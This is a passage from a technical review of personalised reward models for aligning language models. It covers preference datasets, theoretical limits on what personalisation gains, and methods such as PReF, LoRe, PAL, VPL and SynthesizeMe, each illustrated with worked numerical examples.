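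| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators | 67 choices among four answers (median) | At least ten for 2,582 prompts | Yes, on their own and prepared prompts |
| Chatbot Arena | 13,383 website visitors | About 2.5 votes (mean) | Not by design | Yes, on their own prompts |
| Reddit TL;DR | 40 annotators after filtering | About 3,750 pairs (mean) | Yes, for some pairs | Yes, on summaries of Reddit posts |
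| MultiPref | 227 experts and crowdworkers | About 184 pairs (mean) | Four | Yes, on prepared prompts |
| CoVal | About 1,000 participants | Up to 20 rankings of four answers | About 17 per prompt | Yes, on prepared prompts |
| PersonaFeedback | Nine evaluators | Majority labels only | Nine | No, for invented people |
| PersonalLLM | Reward models and mixtures of them | As many as needed | All users | No |
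| P-SOUPS | Simulated users with opposing instructions | As many as needed | All users | No |
| UltraFeedback-based users | Simulated users based on GPT-4's ratings | As many as needed | All users | No |

### What an ideal collection would need

In an ideal collection, real people would each choose the answers they want for themselves on at least a hundred separate prompts. Most prompts would be their own, so that the data reflect what they use a chatbot for. The rest, including some on controversial subjects, would be shared, and everyone would see the same answers to them. Some sets of answers would be deliberately varied, to reveal tastes that don't show up when people choose between default answers. Others would be ordinary chatbot output, to show how much those tastes matter in normal use.

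Participants would also repeat some of their choices later, since the noise ceiling depends on how consistent they are. In a small test of this kind in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, including 74% of those where they had originally found one answer much better and 59% of those where they had found it slightly better. If a person's two choices are independent draws from an unchanged preference, 68% agreement implies a noise ceiling of roughly 80% at most. Ten people are too few to estimate this rate precisely, and it may differ for other kinds of answers.

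Community Alignment comes nearest to this ideal. It combines real opinions, substantial prompt overlap and enough conversations per person to hold some out for testing. It mainly lacks controversial shared prompts and repeated choices. Without repeated choices, researchers can measure how much people disagree with one another, but not how often the same person would choose differently if asked again.

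## What theory says about the gain and the cost

A personalised reward model can reflect a user's preferences even when the majority disagrees, but it first has to learn them from the few choices the user has made. Several mathematical results limit how much personalisation can help and show what determines how hard those preferences are to learn.

### The most that knowing the user can add

Barreto and colleagues describe the gain with a simple game. A player picks one of two answers, A or B, to a given prompt. A random user then chooses between the same answers, and the player scores 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. Let z be the chance that a particular user prefers A. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because people are not always consistent. A player who has to pick before learning who the user is should take the answer that is more popular overall. The average score is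 then

not knowing the user: max(E[z], 1 − E[z]),

where E[z] is the average of z over all users. A player who knows the user can pick the answer that this user prefers more often, which earns

knowing the user: E[max(z, 1 − z)].

The second amount is never smaller than the first. The first is also the highest pairwise accuracy that a global model could reach on this pair, and the second is the highest that a personalised model could reach.

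In the 51-to-49 split discussed earlier, if every user is consistent, a model that doesn't know the user can predict 51% of choices correctly, and one that does can predict them all, a gain of 49 percentage points. If instead all users are nearly indifferent and each picks A 51% of the time, the votes still split 51 to 49, but knowing the user also gives 51% accuracy, so the gain is zero. A developer therefore can't tell from the overall vote on a pair whether personalising would help.

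If A is the more popular answer, the gain simplifies to E[max(0, 1 − 2z)]. Only users who lean towards B add to it, and those who choose B more consistently add more. Differences in how strongly other users prefer A have no effect, because a global model already favours A. Suppose 30% of users lean towards B and everyone chooses their own side 70% of the time. The gain is then 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.12, the difference between the 58% accuracy a global model can reach and the 70% a personalised one can.

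Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, draw a similar conclusion for AI agents that plan and use tools. For example, one user's ideal day in Tokyo may centre on museums and another's on anime. They show that optimising for the individual user is never worse than optimising for the average if the system knows each user's preferences. A model that instead has to estimate z from a handful of choices will sometimes give a user the unpopular answer when the popular one would have suited them.

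### What a global model learns from a divided crowd

With only two answers, a global model favours the more popular one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, compare this to majority voting, because the model's fitted probability that an answer is preferred equals that answer's share of the votes.

The shared probability is least accurate for minority users. In the example with 30% of users leaning towards B, 58% of the votes favour A. The model's prediction is off by 12 points for the majority, who choose A 70% of the time, and by 28 points for the minority, who choose it 30% of the time. If the minority shrinks from 30% to 10% of users, the prediction rises to 66%, and the errors become 4 and 36 points. Li and colleagues proved that, in general, the global model gets further from the minority's preferences as the majority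 grows.

Their result assumes that the model can set the gap between the scores of each pair freely. In PRISM, where nearly every pair has a single vote, such a model would just memorise each recorded choice. Real reward models have to score similar answers similarly, which in effect pools the votes on them. The result can also fail when a prompt has three or more answers, since the vote shares on the different pairs may not fit any single set of scores.

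*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a global Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating another answer from the same pool. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, freely adjustable scores and a small penalty on large scores. Training adjusts each answer's score until its predicted average win rate matches the actual one, apart from a small effect of the penalty, so answers that win more often end up with higher scores.

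For example, suppose three users rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, while two rank them B, C, A. The win rates are as follows.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The global model gives B the highest score, although three of the five users like A best and A beats every other answer in a direct vote. Voting theorists call an answer that wins every such vote a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose the Condorcet winner among the known weaknesses of Borda count that RLHF inherits. The ranking of A and B also depends on C, even though no user likes C best. If the developer removed C from the pool, the model would score A above B.

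This also affects the comparison with a personalised model. Together, the five users make 15 pairwise choices. The global model's order (B, A, C) predicts 10 of these correctly, or 67%, while the order A, B, C would predict 11, or 73%. A perfect personalised model would predict all 15. So about 7 points of its 33-point advantage come from the way Bradley-Terry training combines votes, and a better global ranking could capture them without any information about the user.

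B isn't necessarily a bad choice for a developer who can give only one answer, since every user ranks it first or second and two users rank A last. But Borda count can also give too little weight to people with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If mentioning the grants lowers the benefit by 1 point for each of the 80% who are well off and raises it by 10 points for each of the others, the average gain is 1.2 points. The answer without the grants still wins 80% of the votes, so the model learns not to mention them.

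Better training on the same data would not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous pairwise choices, even with unlimited data. The Bradley-Terry ranking matches that ranking in some cases, such as when users' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. A personalised model can avoid the trade-off between students if it can recognise those who want to read about the grants, because it can then favour the grant information for them and leave it out for the rest.

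Siththaranjan and colleagues also developed a method to detect disagreement without knowing who made each choice. Their model gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. When they trained one version of the model on each half of the data, the prompt and answer explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. On the combined data, that fell to 53%. A developer could use such a drop as a sign that people were judging by different standards, but would still need user identifiers to learn which standard a particular person applies.

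### Why more raters help where more labels do not

To measure the cost of personalising, Barreto and colleagues asked how far a model's loss on its training data can be from its loss across the whole population. Suppose m raters, drawn at random from the population, each label n pairs. For a single model fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ (1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18 × g × m × (within / n + between))], where g = ln(2/δ).

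The terms mean the following:

- "error" is the difference between the model's average loss on the training data and its average loss over all users, with losses capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- δ is the accepted risk that the error exceeds the bound. A 5% risk gives g = 3.7.
- "within" is how much the loss varies from one choice to another by the same user, averaged over users.
- "between" is how much the average loss varies from one user to another.

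The number of labels per rater, n, divides only the "within" term. More labels from the same people give a better estimate of how well the model suits those people, but they can't show whether the sample is unusual. Adding raters reduces the effect of both terms. The table shows the bound at a 5% risk, using illustrative values of 0.04 for the "within" term and 0.01 for the "between" term.

| Raters | Labels per rater | Bound on the error |
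|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

With a budget for 1,000 labels, a developer can collect ten from each of 100 people or one from each of 1,000. The second option more than halves the bound, and even unlimited labels from the 100 people would not lower it as much. Barreto and colleagues conclude from the bound that a fixed budget is best spent on one label per rater, though they acknowledge that recruiting so many people may not be practical.

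One label per rater can't show whether people disagree. Suppose that 10% of users prefer B, the rest prefer A, and each label matches the user's true preference 70% of the time. Then 34% of labels favour B. The labels would look the same if everybody preferred A and each label were right 66% of the time. Personalising could help only in the first case. With no other information about the raters, a developer needs at least two labels from the same people to tell these cases apart.

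Barreto and colleagues also apply their bound to unseen users by treating adaptation as part of the model. Each user then supplies a separate set of labels for adaptation, in addition to the one label per rater that is best according to the bound.

Their second result covers a model that training selects from a class of possible models. Its loss on the population is at most the lowest loss that any model in the class could achieve, plus a penalty. The penalty is similar to the bound above but also grows with the logarithm of the size of the class. (Most classes are infinite, so "size" here means the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class to a given precision.)

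A personalised model can ignore the user, so a class of personalised models includes all the global ones. Its lowest achievable loss is therefore never higher than the global class's. If all users have the same preferences, however, the best personalised model is no better than the best global one, and a personalised model will generally need more data to reach the same accuracy because its class is larger.

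If users disagree, the lowest achievable loss can fall a good deal. The loss may also vary less between users, which would reduce the penalty, but the larger class increases it. The result doesn't show which effect is larger. It gives only upper bounds, so a model with a worse bound could still perform better in practice.

Barreto and colleagues write that a developer can use a much larger class without greatly increasing the penalty, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the class's size. This holds when users share most of the model and each has only a few weights of their own, but not when each user has a separate model. If there are N possible global models, giving each of 1,000 users their own choice among them creates N^1000 combinations, and the logarithm becomes 1,000 times as large.

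### How many labels one person must supply

A small example shows how the size of the minority affects the number of labels a person must provide. Suppose each user is on one of two sides, such as preferring formal or casual answers. Each label shows the user's true side 70% of the time. A simple personalised model assigns the user to the side that most of their labels favour. For three labels, the chance that this is correct is

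0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

The last column of the next table gives the resulting pairwise accuracy on the user's future choices. It is lower because even a user whose side has been correctly identified chooses against it 30% of the time.

| Model | Chance of identifying the user's side | Accuracy on new choices |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, 1 label | 70% | 58% |
| Personalised, 3 labels | 78% | 61% |
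| Personalised, 5 labels | 84% | 63% |
| Personalised, 9 labels | 90% | 66% |
| Global, 30% dissenters | 70% | 58% |
| Global, 10% dissenters | 90% | 66% |

The global model assigns every user to the majority's side, so its accuracy equals the majority's share of users. Personalising improves accuracy only when the chance of identifying a user's side exceeds that share. With 30% dissenters, one label per user ties with the global model and three labels beat it. With 10% dissenters, the global model is right for 90% of users. Seven labels identify a user's side 87% of the time, which is not enough, and nine do so 90.1% of the time, a lead too small to notice.

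Even with unlimited labels, accuracy on new choices would rise only to 70%. Personalising could add at most 12 points when 30% of users dissent and 4 points when 10% do. When the minority is small, personalising is therefore harder and adds less accuracy on average, though it matters a great deal to the dissenters.

The number of labels needed depends heavily on how consistent people are. If each label matched the user's true side 80% of the time, five labels would be enough to beat the global model when 10% of users dissent.

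The example is also optimistic in assuming that every label is about the one quality on which users differ. If only one in five pairs differed noticeably in formality, a user would have to judge about 45 pairs to provide nine useful labels. The average PRISM participant supplied roughly 45 judgments in total.

### Starting from what other users want

The simple personalised model above uses no information about other users. A better one starts from a prior, an expectation about a new user based on earlier users, and updates it as the new user's labels come in.

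With 10% dissenters, the odds are 9 to 1 that a new user is on the majority's side. Each label for the other side shifts the odds against the majority by a factor of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. Two labels shift them by a factor of 5.4, which is less than the starting 9, but three shift them by 12.7. The best rule is therefore to assume that the user agrees with the majority unless their dissenting labels outnumber the others by at least three.

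| Labels per user | Correct without the prior | Correct with the prior | Dissenters correct with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 78% | 91% | 34% |
| 5 | 84% | 93% | 53% |
| 9 | 90% | 95% | 73% |

With an accurate prior, the personalised model does at least as well as the global one from the start. It is slightly better with three labels, whereas a personalised model without the prior needs nine.

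The prior improves average accuracy but makes the model slower to adapt to minority users. After three labels, the model with the prior identifies only 34% of the dissenters, compared with 78% without it, because it treats their first few dissenting labels as probable mistakes. Dissenters still do better than under the global model, which is always wrong about them. A developer who looks only at average accuracy would choose the prior and might not notice the slower adaptation.

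A prior can also be wrong. Suppose a company learned the prior in the table from its existing customers, then entered a new market where half the users are on each side. With three labels, the model would be right for 66% of the new users, compared with 78% without a prior.

Developers can include a prior in several ways. Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a shared population term and a personal deviation. Training penalises large weights, so the deviation stays close to zero unless the user's own pairs support a larger one. Setting all the deviations to zero gives a global model. *MiCRo* (2025) instead treats the population as a mixture of groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry model. This kind of prior can represent two opposed camps, whereas a single average would place a new user between them.

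*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tested a mixture prior with simulated students. The students arrived one at a time, and each asked a tutoring system 24 questions. The system answered every question in two of six teaching styles, and a language model playing the student chose between the two answers. The system started with no preference data. It learned its prior from the students who had finished and updated it with each choice the current student made.

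The researchers measured regret, meaning how much worse the displayed answers were for the student than the best available one. Some regret is unavoidable because the system must always show two different styles. On students and topics not used in its design, the system removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable regret that random pairs would have caused. The best fixed weights the researchers found for each student, chosen with hindsight, removed a little less than twice as much. These figures combine the effects of the prior and of adapting to each student, so they don't measure the prior's contribution alone.

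### Whether the users are varied enough

A prior and a set of shared features both depend on what the model can learn from earlier users. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, gives a condition for how varied those users must be. For a model with shared features and user weights, the users' weights must together cover every direction in which changing the features could alter someone's best answer.

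Suppose answers have two features, formality and length, which one user weights (1, 1) and another (2, 2). Both users' choices depend only on the sum of the features, so it is impossible to tell from their labels how much of an answer's appeal comes from each. If the second user's weights were (1, 2) instead, the labels could be used to separate the two features. Users must trade the features off differently, but they don't need opposite tastes, since both users in this example like formal answers and long ones. Kang proves that users' trade-offs differ enough whenever the matrix E[λλᵀ] has full rank, where λ is a user's list of weights and E averages over users. The matrix has full rank for the second pair of users but not for the first.

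The theorems concern a system that keeps learning from its users' choices. If the condition holds, a learner that always acts on its current best estimate keeps its total regret (the expected loss from its mistakes) below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, the total regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of time.

Both theorems rest on strong assumptions:

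- There is a fixed, finite set of users, who keep returning.
- Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, or its extension to more than two answers.
- The true features and weights belong to the class of models that the learner considers. This class is bounded, and its scores vary continuously.
- For every user and almost every prompt, the best answer leads the runner-up by at least some minimum margin, so there are no near-ties.

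The diversity condition always holds under Kang's stated assumptions. A lemma in the paper's appendix shows that, under these assumptions, any model that would give users worse answers also predicts their choices measurably worse, and a theorem there shows that this property is equivalent to the diversity condition. Kang describes the condition as both necessary and sufficient, but the necessity claim rests on a theorem about what happens when the condition fails, which never occurs under these assumptions.

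In the two-feature example, if the only users have weights (1, 1) and (2, 2), the model can serve both using the sum of formality and length, so it never needs to separate the two features. That would matter only if a new user cared about length alone. Diversity among the original users is therefore most valuable for serving unseen users, whom Kang's theorems don't cover.

Even when regret is bounded, it can take a very long time to stop growing. Kang simulated 10 users and 10 features for 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 choices per user. Most of the regret came early, but the last mistaken recommendation came after more than 100,000 rounds in one run and nearly 380,000 in another. Such a guarantee is therefore of little use for judging a model that has only a few dozen choices from each person.

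## How personalised reward models are built

Personalised reward models differ mainly in how much of the model is specific to each user. The developer has to produce that part for each new user.

### A separate model for each user

The simplest design trains a separate reward model for each user on that user's preference pairs alone. The models share only the pretrained language model they start from, and each new user requires another round of training. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, consider this approach often infeasible. Learning a user's preferences from scratch typically takes thousands of labelled examples, far more than a typical PRISM participant supplied, and the developer would have to train and maintain a model for every user.

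A version that needs less compute trains a global model, freezes all of it except the last layer, and refits that layer for each user. The last layer computes a weighted sum of numbers that describe the answer. Barreto and colleagues use this design as a baseline for their own. Its weakness is that the global model learns those numbers without information about who made each choice. Where formal and casual tastes cancel out, as in the earlier example of two users, the global loss does not train the network to represent formality. The pretrained language model may represent it anyway, but a refitted last layer may not be able to recover it.

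### A learned vector for each user

Li and colleagues use one language model for all users and give it an extra input that depends on the user. A language model turns each token of a prompt (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. In front of the prompt, they add a few embeddings that do not correspond to any words. They train these embeddings together with the model to make each user's recorded choices more probable.

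In the individualised version,

user's embedding = generic embedding + user's offset.

Each user has their own offset from a generic embedding that all users share. In an experiment with GPT-J, the embedding was ten tokens long, or about 41,000 numbers per user. A cluster-based version makes each user's embedding a weighted mixture of K shared embeddings, so only the K weights are specific to each user. Experiments on PRISM used K = 10 and K = 100. Either version can also include a written description of the user, which the model processes like any other text.

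The training loss has two parts:

loss = α × (loss with the user's embedding) + (1 − α) × (loss with the generic embedding).

Suppose the chosen answer leads by 2 points with the user's own embedding, but the two answers tie with the generic one. The two losses are 0.13 and 0.69, so with α = 0.5 the total is 0.41. Setting α to 0 would train only a global model. If α were 1, the generic embedding would be arbitrary, because we could add any vector to it and subtract the same vector from every offset without changing any user's embedding. The generic part of the loss prevents this by training the generic embedding to predict everybody's choices.

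Unseen users receive the generic embedding. Without a written description, the model treats them much as a global model would, even if they have already supplied some preference pairs. A developer could fit an offset to those pairs, but a handful of choices is very little evidence for estimating the offset's 41,000 numbers.

Li and colleagues apply their method to direct preference optimisation, so the language model also serves as the reward model. An answer's score depends on how much more probable it is under the personalised model than under the original. The two-part loss would work equally well with a separate reward model. It requires an identifier for each user, but users don't need to see the same prompts.

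### Shared features and user weights

A more common design reduces the personal part to a short list of weights. Barreto and colleagues call their version a reward-feature model. Shenfeld and colleagues call theirs PReF, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, proposed almost the same model at about the same time. In each case, a neural network reads a prompt x and an answer y and produces K numbers, the shared features φ. The score for user u is their weighted sum:

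r(x, y, u) = w₁ × φ₁(x, y) + … + w_K × φ_K(x, y).

Each user has their own weights w. Suppose the features are detail and friendliness. Ana's weights are 0.8 for detail and 0.2 for friendliness, and Ben's are the reverse.

| Answer | Detail | Friendliness | Score for Ana | Score for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Answer A scores 1.4 points higher than answer B for Ana, so the model predicts an 80% chance that she will choose A. For Ben, B scores 0.4 points higher, so the predicted chance that he will choose B is 60%. The two answers have the same features for both users.

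Training learns the features and the weights together. If Ana chooses A, the training step changes her weights and also moves the features of the two answers further apart in the direction she favours. The change to each feature is proportional to her weight on it, so her choice affects the detail feature four times as strongly as the friendliness feature. The network therefore learns to recognise detail mainly from people who care about it.

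Training doesn't specify which qualities the features should measure, such as detail or friendliness, so a learned feature need not match any quality that a person could name. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that many combinations of features and weights produce identical scores. For example, doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the scores unchanged, as does blending the features together and adjusting the weights to compensate. This weakens Barreto and colleagues' argument that the weighted sum should make the model easier to interpret.

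With the features frozen, fitting an unseen user's weights is ordinary logistic regression, so the procedure can't get stuck in a poor local solution. But the best fit to very few choices can still be extreme. Suppose a new user, Cara, has two weights that sum to 1, w on detail and 1 − w on the other feature. If answer A scores 2 points higher than B on detail and 1 point lower on the other feature, A leads by 2w − (1 − w), or 3w − 1. If Cara chooses A, her choice is most probable when w = 1, so the fitted weights are 1 for detail and 0 for the other feature.

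Cara then compares two more answers, C and D. C leads by 1 in detail but trails by 2 in friendliness, so D's overall lead is 2 − 3w. If she chooses D, the probability of both her choices is

sigmoid(3w − 1) × sigmoid(2 − 3w),

which is highest at w = 0.5. One extra choice has halved her estimated weight on detail. Several of the methods described below try to make such early estimates more stable.

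### How the three versions differ

In LoRe, Bose and colleagues require each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. A user who dislikes detail cannot be given a negative weight for it, so the network has to learn a separate feature for brevity. PReF and the reward-feature model allow negative weights. LoRe also averages the loss over each user's pairs before adding up the users, so people who labelled many pairs have no extra influence on the features, unlike in the usual global model.

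LoRe's features can take little compute to learn. In its simplest form, the developer freezes a pretrained reward model and trains one matrix that turns the model's internal representation of an answer into K features. Other forms replace the matrix with a small neural network or also adjust the language model's earlier layers.

Barreto and colleagues point out that a model with too few features cannot represent the ways in which users differ. If there are as many features as raters, training could give each rater a private feature that is of little use to anyone else, and the model would again be a collection of separate models. They also suggest adding hand-made features, such as a measure of safety, to the learned ones.

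PReF's distinctive step is how it chooses starting values for training. Because the score multiplies unknown weights by unknown features, the loss has many local minima, and the result can depend heavily on random starting values. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore derive the starting values from a table of choices, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. If two users made the same choice in every column and a third always chose the opposite, a single feature could describe the whole table, with weights of +1, +1 and −1. Singular value decomposition, a standard method for approximating a table with a few such patterns, can find this structure without using the content of the answers. PReF starts from these patterns, then adjusts the weights and features to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A penalty on large user weights fixes the scale of the weights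 and features.

This starting point depends on several users judging the same prompts, as Shenfeld and colleagues assume they do. In PRISM, almost every column would contain only one choice. If empty cells count as zero, the decomposition just recovers individual users' rows, which do not show which users are similar. The later training step does not need this overlap, because the network can give similar features to similar answers and so connect users who never judged the same answers. LoRe and the reward-feature model rely on this connection from the beginning.

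PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new user. If the answers in each of Cara's pairs so far differed only in how detailed they were, her weight on friendliness could be almost anything, so the most useful next pair would differ in friendliness. The method calculates which combination of features has the most uncertain weight given her earlier choices, then steers a language model to write two answers that differ in that combination. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate a user's weights from 10 to 20 such questions.

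### Prototype users

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents each user as a mixture of K prototype users, where the user's own weights are non-negative and sum to 1. It learns the prototypes from all users' preference pairs, so they need not resemble any real person.

In the PAL-A version, every user has an ideal point, and answers closer to it score higher. Suppose answers vary only in formality, from 0 to 10, and the two prototypes have ideal points at 2 and 10. A user weighted equally between them has an ideal point of 6. If the score is the negative squared distance, an answer at 5 scores −1 and an answer at 9 scores −9, so the user prefers the moderately formal answer. A model that only multiplied formality by a user weight could not represent this preference, because more formality would always be better or always worse.

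The two designs are more closely related than they look. For an answer at s and an ideal at a,

−(s − a)² = −s² + 2as − a².

The a² term is the same for every answer, so it does not affect comparisons. The user's taste affects them only through 2as, a feature (s) multiplied by a personal weight (2a). Adding s² as another feature, with the same weight for everyone, would reproduce the ideal-point model in this example. In the full method, a neural network transforms both the answers and the ideal points, so the relationship between a user's K weights and their scores can be more complicated.

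PAL-A uses the same ideal point for every prompt. PAL-B lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, so it can represent someone who wants formal wording in a job application and casual wording in a chat. In PAL-B, each prototype is a function that maps a prompt to a preferred direction, and an answer scores higher when it better matches the user's mixture of those directions. Bose and colleagues show that PAL-B is a special case of the weighted-sum formula, with one feature for each prototype.

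To add a new user, PAL has to learn only K weights, one for each prototype. Chen and colleagues suggest using the average of all seen users until the new user has supplied some preference pairs. PAL needs user identifiers, but users don't have to judge the same prompts. Its main restriction is that every user must lie between the prototypes. For example, if the prototypes have ideals at 2 and 10, no mixture of them can represent a user whose ideal is 0.

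### Turning a few pairs into a description of the user

All the weight-based methods above solve a small fitting problem for each new user. Variational preference learning (VPL) replaces the fitting with a trained network called an encoder, which takes several of a user's labelled pairs and outputs a description of the user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, built it in these steps:

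1. A language model converts each prompt and answer into numbers.
2. The encoder processes each labelled pair, then combines the results for one user.
3. It outputs a normal distribution over possible values of a latent vector z, a list of numbers that stands for the user's tastes.
4. The method draws a z from this distribution and gives it to a shared scoring network along with the new answer.

Training chooses pairs from one user as input and asks the model to predict other choices by the same person. For each predicted choice,

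loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) + KL(user's distribution ‖ prior).

The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution for this user is from a fixed prior. It is zero if the encoder outputs the prior for every user, so encoding information about a user lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than it increases the KL penalty. Training can also produce a scoring network whose output doesn't depend on z.

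All users share the encoder and the scoring network. Each user contributes only labelled pairs, and adding a new user means running the encoder on their pairs. Poddar and colleagues found it essential on larger datasets to repeat each training choice four or eight times, giving the encoder a different selection of the same user's pairs each time.

According to Poddar and colleagues, VPL needs only ordinary preference data with several pairs from each annotator. It does not formally require annotators to share prompts, but in their UltraFeedback experiments the encoder's input came from a small common set of pairs, 100 for one language model and 16 for another. They compare this to a survey in which each user answers two to eight known questions. With only 16 possible questions, an encoder could memorise what each answer indicates about the user. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts,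 so an encoder trained on PRISM has the harder task of interpreting pairs it has never seen.

Poddar and colleagues found that VPL could produce scores of very different sizes for different values of z. When training simulated robots, they therefore replaced the raw score with an option's average probability of beating other options, which always lies between 0 and 1.

### Learning to adapt

Group preference optimisation (GPO) also predicts new preferences from a few examples, but it can use each example directly instead of compressing them all into one vector. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) train a separate transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict preferences. Its input is a set of answers with known preferences, followed by the answers whose preferences it predicts.

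Each training step picks one group of people, randomly splits the group's data into examples and targets, and adjusts the transformer to predict the targets. The number of examples varies randomly, so the transformer learns to work with both short and long histories. Zhao and colleagues removed the part of the network that records word order because the order of someone's past choices should not matter. They also joined each answer and its preference into a single input to keep the two together.

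All groups share GPO's trained transformer, which takes examples from a new group as input and needs no further training. A "group" can be a single person, and the method can handle preference pairs. Its first main tests, however, used survey questions put to 22 demographic groups in the US and to people in 14 countries. The task was to predict what share of a group chose each option. The groups answered the same questions, although the formula allows each group to have different ones.

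Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any*, again uses shared features and user weights but learns a better starting point for the weights. Training splits each user's pairs into a support set and a query set. An inner step makes a few small adjustments to the shared starting weights to fit the support set. An outer step measures the loss of the adjusted weights on the query set, then changes the starting point and the features so that the same few adjustments would give a lower loss. The starting point therefore doesn't have to suit the average user well, as long as a few adjustments lead to good weights.

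Suppose Cara starts with the shared weights of 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for friendliness. She again chooses A, which leads by 2 in detail and trails by 1 in friendliness. With a step size of 0.2, one adjustment changes her weights to 0.65 and 0.42. (Weights in this method need not sum to 1.) Her estimate moves towards detail without jumping to the extreme, whereas it did jump there when we searched for the best fit to one choice.

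In the outer step, Meta Reward Modeling also gives extra weight to users whose choices it predicts badly, which is meant to stop training from favouring the majority. However, a user's loss can be high because their tastes are unusual or because they choose inconsistently, and the loss alone does not show which. The method needs enough pairs from every training user to fill both sets, but users do not need to have judged the same prompts.

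### Keeping a distribution for each user

A fitted weight of 0.65 looks the same whether it is based on one choice or a hundred. Lee and colleagues address this with variational reward factorization (VRF), a 2026 method that combines an encoder like VPL's with shared features and user weights.

The encoder turns each of a user's pairs into a normal distribution over possible tastes. VRF combines these by giving each pair influence in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Suppose tastes lie on a single scale. One pair suggests a value of 2 with variance 1, and a less informative pair suggests 6 with variance 4. Their precisions are 1 and 0.25, so the combined estimate is

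(2 × 1 + 6 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 2.8,

with variance 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. A simple average would have been 4.

VRF then compares the user's distribution with K shared distributions, one for each feature. The closer the match in mean and spread, the more weight that feature gets for that user. Training keeps the shared distributions apart so that they don't all represent the same taste.

The loss also discounts predictions about which the features disagree. For Ana, A leads by 2 in detail and trails by 1 in friendliness. With her weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the average lead is 1.4, as before, and the weighted variance of the two leads is 1.44. VRF predicts her choice with

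sigmoid(1.4 / √(1 + π × 1.44 / 8)) = sigmoid(1.12),

or 75%, compared with 80% in the ordinary model. If all her weight were on one feature, the variance would be zero and there would be no discount.

The discount divides the score difference between two responses by a positive number, so it cannot change which response scores higher. For fixed weights and features, it therefore has no direct effect on pairwise accuracy and can help only by changing what the model learns in training.

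Neither measure of uncertainty fully reflects how unclear a user's preferences are. The variance of a user's distribution always falls as pairs arrive, even if they conflict. For example, two pairs that suggest −5 and +5, each with variance 1, give a combined estimate of 0 with variance 0.5. The discount in the loss depends on how the user's weight is spread across features, so a user known to care equally about detail and friendliness receives the same discount as one whose tastes are unclear.

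VRF adds an unseen user by running the encoder once on a few of that user's labelled pairs, with no fitting. Training requires user identifiers and enough pairs per user to split into encoder inputs and prediction targets, but users don't need to have labelled the same prompts.

### Writing the user down in words

Other methods describe the user in ordinary language and give the description to a language model that judges answers. In the simplest form of in-context personalisation, the developer pastes the user's past preference pairs into the prompt, but these pairs don't show why the user preferred each answer. For example, a user who chose a short answer recommending a train may prefer short answers or may prefer travelling by train.

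SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues, proposes explanations and tests them:

1. A language model reads some of the user's pairs without their labels, suggests which answer the user would prefer and why, and makes a prediction. The method discards the explanation if the prediction is wrong.
2. It repeats this for ten random selections of pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user.
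3. The language model turns the surviving explanations into a short persona, a written profile of the user.
4. With the persona as context, another ten trials select the most informative past pairs to include as examples.

The finished prompt contains the persona and the examples. A language model can use it to judge answers directly, or the developer can supply it to a trained reward model. The language model and the instructions for writing a persona are the same for every user. Ryan and colleagues optimised those instructions on PRISM users. For an unseen user, the developer follows the same four steps. The method is intended for people with only about 5 to 15 preference pairs, and it does not need different users to have judged answers to the same prompts.

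The tests use very little data, so a wrong explanation can pass by luck. If a user has four pairs left for testing and the predictions from all ten sets of explanations are independent random guesses, there is a 48% chance that at least one set gets all four right. However, the user can read a written persona and point out mistakes, which is impossible with a latent vector.

SynthesizeMe writes one persona per user, but the same person may want brief answers while driving and expressive ones in a relaxed conversation. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates a new persona for each situation. The model reads the current prompt, the user's past choices and any stated preferences. It then writes a persona, derives weighted scoring criteria, and scores the answers against them.

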